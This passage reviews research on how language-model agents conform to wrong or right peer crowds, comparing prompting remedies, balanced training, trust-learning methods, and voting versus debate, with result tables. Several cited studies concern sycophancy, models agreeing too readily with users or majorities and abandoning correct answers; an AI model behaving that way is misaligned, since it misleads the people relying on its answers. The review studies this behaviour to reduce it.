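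Agents that weigh evidence correctly can also herd. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, prove that agents deciding one after another will form an information cascade if each uses a language model to interpret text and a separate Bayesian program to decide. Unlike the models in the trading game, the Bayesian program weighs earlier choices correctly.

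## Whether a model can resist wrong crowds and still learn from right ones

Telling a model to stand firm makes it less likely to follow a wrong crowd, but usually also less likely to learn from a right one. Models do better at both when they can check the answer independently, and some kinds of training also help. A group can avoid part of the problem by collecting its members' answers before they see one another's.

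### Scoring a remedy twice

Without any remedy, Hussain and Nielbo's models kept 74.9% of the MMLU answers they had got right alone when four peers were all wrong (Resistance), and corrected 59.6% of their mistakes when all four were right (Receptivity). Resistance was 41.1% and Receptivity 70.0% on GPQA, and they were 17.8% and 94.3% on SimpleQA.

A test with only wrong crowds can't show whether a remedy also makes the model reject correct answers. Suppose a remedy raises Resistance by 8 points and lowers Receptivity by 15. The model then keeps 8 more correct answers in every 100 disagreements where it is right, but misses 15 more corrections in every 100 where the crowd is right. Accuracy improves only if the model is right in more than about two thirds of its disagreements with the crowd. A model will rarely be right that often against four independent peers as accurate as itself, though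 it might be against four copies of a weaker model.

### Six remedies

Hussain and Nielbo took four remedies from Zhu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues, and wrote the last two in this list themselves:

- Devil's advocate changes one of the four peers, who now disagrees with the other three and names a different wrong answer.
- Question distillation tells the model to focus on the question and the facts, and to ignore how the others framed their answers.
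- Empowered persona tells the model that it is a "confident, independent expert" who should not defer to others just because they agree.
- Reflection asks the model to reconsider the question "on its own merits" before it answers.
- Anchored reconsideration tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right.
- Reasoning first asks the model to work through the question step by step, in up to 2,048 tokens, and then answer.

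The first five require an immediate answer. The table gives the average change in percentage points across the 23 models.

| Method | MMLU Resistance | MMLU Receptivity | GPQA Resistance | GPQA Receptivity | SimpleQA Resistance | SimpleQA Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
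| Empowered persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Reflection added the most Resistance on every set of questions, but on the two multiple-choice sets it reduced Receptivity by almost twice as much. Devil's advocate had little effect, and on MMLU it made 14 of the 23 models less resistant. Anchored reconsideration was the most surprising failure, because Hussain and Nielbo designed it to raise both scores. They tested only one wording of each method, and they shortened reflection and question distillation, which originally took several turns, to a single prompt.

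### Why the instructions fall on one line

When Hussain and Nielbo plot Resistance against Receptivity, the five immediate-answer methods and the untreated models fall close to a downward line. The line accounts for 88% of the variation on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. Six averages alone are weak evidence of a trend, but the slope is also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on GPQA and SimpleQA.

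Suppose a model holds each of its answers with one of three levels of confidence, measured as the odds it gives its own answer over the one its peers name.

| Odds in favour of its own answer | Share of its right answers | Share of its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 3 to 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 17% | 45% |

If the model treats four agreeing peers as 4 to 1 evidence for their answer, it keeps only its answers in the top row, which gives a Resistance of 75% and a Receptivity of 60%. An instruction to trust itself more might cut the peers' weight to 2 to 1. The model then keeps the middle row as well, so Resistance rises to 83% and Receptivity falls to 45%, which is close to what reflection did on MMLU. The model is equally confident in the right and wrong answers in the middle row, so no instruction about whom to trust can make it keep only the right ones. Shapira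 and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told models not to agree too readily with users.

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a model needs new information to rise above the line, because new wording only changes how much it favours its own answer. That follows only if the model already makes full use of the information it has. If its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, it could get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones without new information, and both scores would rise.

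The scripted peers also used the same wording whether they were right or wrong, so a model could not tell a right crowd from a wrong one by its arguments. Real peers who are right can often explain why, so the trade-off between resisting wrong crowds and learning from right ones may be less steep in a live discussion.

### When reasoning raises both scores

Reasoning first is the only method that raised both averages on MMLU, although either gain could be due to chance. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 where it mostly has to recall the answer.

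| Subjects | Resistance without reasoning | With reasoning | Receptivity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Resistance rose by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 on derivable subjects, but neither score changed significantly on recall subjects. Easier questions don't explain the gain, because the models working alone answered 66.0% of derivable questions correctly, compared with 79.2% of recall questions.

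A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't depend on its peers, and so a reason to keep its first answer or switch to theirs, depending on which the derivation supports. This works only if the derivation is usually right. Many GPQA questions also have derivable answers, but these models got most of them wrong, and reasoning there, like the other methods, raised Resistance but lowered Receptivity.

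Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen that reasoning helped on MMLU but not elsewhere, so they could have chosen the division to fit the result. To check this, they had a rater who knew nothing about the study apply the written criterion, and the rater agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, all except astronomy. They also split each list of subjects in half and found the same pattern in both halves. These checks make a biased division unlikely, but they reuse the same models and questions. The Receptivity gain is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

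A bigger problem is that Receptivity counts every switch to the right answer, whatever caused it. A model that gets a question wrong when it must answer immediately might get it right by reasoning, without any peers. Hussain and Nielbo did not test the models reasoning alone, so some or all of the 9.6 points could come from models correcting their own mistakes. Such corrections improve accuracy, but they aren't evidence that the model learned from the crowd.

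Later work does not settle whether a model can resist wrong crowds and still learn from right ones. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning halved the rate at which models followed wrong majorities, but they didn't test majorities that were right, so reasoning may also have made the models harder to correct.

Hussain and Nielbo predict that search or other tools would work where reasoning doesn't, because a model could look up a date that it can't derive. They did not test this, and nobody else seems to have tested it directly. *The Troy Moment* (2026) offers indirect support from teams of coding agents. When one agent posted a diagnosis of a bug, the others could easily check it, and they typically inspected the code or the test themselves before endorsing it or changing course. A direct test would give the same agents right and wrong claims, with and without the tools.

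### Training on right and wrong partners

Developers can also train a model to resist wrong answers and accept right ones, but success depends heavily on whether the training includes cases where others are right. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models argue about trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using only cases where the model should resist persuasion, only cases where it should accept it, or an equal mix.

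Before training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation 60.8% of the time. Training only to resist cut this to 15.1%, and balanced training cut it to 22.7%. But on a test where the partner was right half the time, the resist-only models rejected too many good answers, while balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. Balanced training also helped when a strong model worked with a weaker one. The pair's accuracy had depended on which model spoke first, and a bad order lowered it by 8.7 points, but after the training the order hardly mattered.

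The trained models switched when they assigned the suggested answer a higher probability than their own. They were making better use of existing knowledge, which the argument from new information doesn't account for. But the test had one partner instead of a crowd, so it doesn't show whether the models would handle a unanimous group equally well. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes a similar method, Holistic DPO, which also mixes good and bad persuasion.

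Balanced training was less reliable in a newer study. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on four sets of questions. In some examples a user pushed a wrong answer without evidence, and in others a reference note supported the right one. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure on a fact-checking task lowered the rate at which it gave up correct answers by 32.9 points, but also lowered the rate at which it corrected its mistakes when shown good evidence by about 50 points. Training on both goals together failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the resist-only training improved the same Llama model on both measures for questions about little-known people and things. The study did not test crowds, and its corrections always came with evidence,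 which should make them easier to accept than an unsupported answer from four peers.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which steers a model's attention instead of retraining it, also scores both sycophancy and stubbornness. But it uses only questions that the model initially answered correctly, and measures stubbornness with invented context that supports a different answer. It therefore doesn't show whether others could correct the model when it is actually wrong.

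### KAIROS

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a quiz that a model takes alongside three to six peers. The model sees four earlier rounds, then a new question with the peers' answers. Each peer repeats the answer the model gave alone, gives a tempting alternative, or gives an alternative that is easier to judge. If the model's answer alone was wrong, the easier alternative is the right answer.

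KAIROS therefore includes correct peers, but few correct crowds. If each of three peers picks one of these behaviours at random, at least one will offer the correction 70% of the time, but all three will only 4% of the time. The history is also a flawed measure of reliability, because it varies how often a peer has agreed with the model, not how often the peer has been right. The published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, describes this as rapport.

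Song and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries several answers and receives a reward for correct ones. The table shows results averaged across five small models and four kinds of task.

| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 45% |
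| Reinforcement learning with peers in the prompt | 66% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning raised both figures by about the same amount and left the gap at 5 points. The models seem to have improved at answering the questions but not much at handling peers. The abstract reports that robustness fell compared with the untrained models, but the detailed results describe it as comparable, which fits these averages.

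Including peers in training made a bigger difference than is apparent from the averages. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-7B trained without peers scored 83.5% when tested alone and 65.3% when tested with peers. The version trained with peers scored 76.7% alone and 74.3% with them.

### Learning whom to trust

Training with peers can also teach a model to copy them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models with two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and rewarded only correct final answers. When both peers were wrong in the test, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on maths problems fell from 73.0% to 5.4%. The same model trained without peers solved 64.9% alone. When the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 48.7%.

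The models had also not learned from the peers' records whom to trust. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' reliability, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong, accuracy with the reasoning shown fell only to 81.1%. The models were apparently judging the current arguments, which is reasonable when arguments are available.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task in two. The model first sees only the past rounds and names the most reliable peer, earning a separate reward if it is right. It then sees the new question and the peers' answers, together with its summary of their records. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% when it saw only the peers' answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when it also saw their reasoning. Larger models could use the two steps without extra training. In a test with one truthful and three deceptive peers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy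 on MMLU-Pro rose from 84.4% to 97.8%.

A track record is the kind of new information that Hussain and Nielbo think is necessary. But these main tests always included at least one strong peer, and in the deceptive version that peer was always right, so a model could score perfectly by copying it. When the reliable peer's record became misleading, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The method therefore protects a model from a wrong majority by making it more dependent on one trusted peer. To show that a model also resists crowds in which every peer is wrong, the tests would need to include such crowds, and the training probably would too.

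### Voting before anyone talks

A group can avoid most of the trade-off by asking every member for an answer before showing anyone the others' answers. The members then have no crowd to resist, and a vote can still use what they know.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared such a vote with debate among five copies of a model on seven tests. They tried three debate formats, each with two, three and five rounds, and the table shows the one with the best average.

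| Model | One copy | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher on average than that debate format for both models, but with Qwen the whole advantage came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate format 76%. On the other six tests, Qwen's two averages were almost equal, while voting with Llama still led by about two points.

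Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate doesn't improve the average agent's belief. They model each agent's belief as an urn of balls marked with answers, and each answer the agent hears adds a ball marked with that answer. If every urn holds three right balls and two wrong ones, a neighbour gives the right answer 60% of the time. A right answer raises the listener's share of right balls to 4/6, and a wrong one lowers it to 3/6, so on average the share stays at 60%.

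Voting does better because independent errors tend to cancel. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion led them all to one answer without improving their average accuracy, that answer would be right only 60% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers without judging them, but judging answers is the main reason to hold a debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) changes that assumption and proves that debate helps on average if agents share their confidence and that confidence tracks correctness. Kumaran found that stated confidence mostly tracks commitment, so this condition is hard to rely on.

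A changed answer is not a good sign of progress either. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a panel's verdicts with those of a single reference model on whether texts were faithful to their sources. Where the verdicts differed, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. Agents also change some answers without any influence from peers, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* includes a control in which each agent reconsiders after seeing only its own earlier answer.

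### When discussion beats a vote

Voting can't help when most members start out wrong because each has only part of the evidence. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave agents different clues that pointed to the right answer only in combination. In each round they recorded what every agent said publicly and what it answered in a separate private query. They then estimated three rates:

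- c is how often an agent whose private answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is how often such an agent also gives the majority's answer in private.
- γ is how often agents who meet disagreement change from wrong to right, minus how often they change from right to wrong.

If only a few agents are right, their number multiplies each round by about

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ.

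The first product is the loss from right agents who hide their view and then abandon it, and the second is the gain when they speak up. The right minority grows only if c, the rate at which its agents withhold their view, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, that limit is about 55%. The minority then grows by 16% a round if its agents withhold their view 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold it 70% of the time.

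Across nine models, the further withholding rose above this limit, the less discussion improved on the initial vote. Two of three outside tests showed the same pattern. In the third, agents who reconsidered became less accurate on balance, so speaking up could not help. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit of discussion. The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers forced every dissenter to go along with the majority. Forcing them all to speak up helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models in that test already gave their private answers in public.

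Switching reasoning off also increased the benefit, which seems to contradict the MMLU result. Reasoning models withheld dissent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily in private and mostly shared clues that supported their own view. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, gained more from discussion because it shared the decisive clues more often. The results may conflict because an MMLU maths question contains everything needed to check the answer, while an agent with one clue can reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

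Some procedures are meant to preserve independent judgments during a discussion. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* proposes Private Anchor, which collects private replies from each agent to slow the convergence of opinions. It needs four or five model calls per agent in each round after the first. In conversations with a user, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has a model write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the next message. This record lets the model compare the new message with something specific, but it could also make the model keep a mistaken answer, as Gemma did when it could see its first answer. These procedures therefore need to be tested with right crowds as much as the prompts do.
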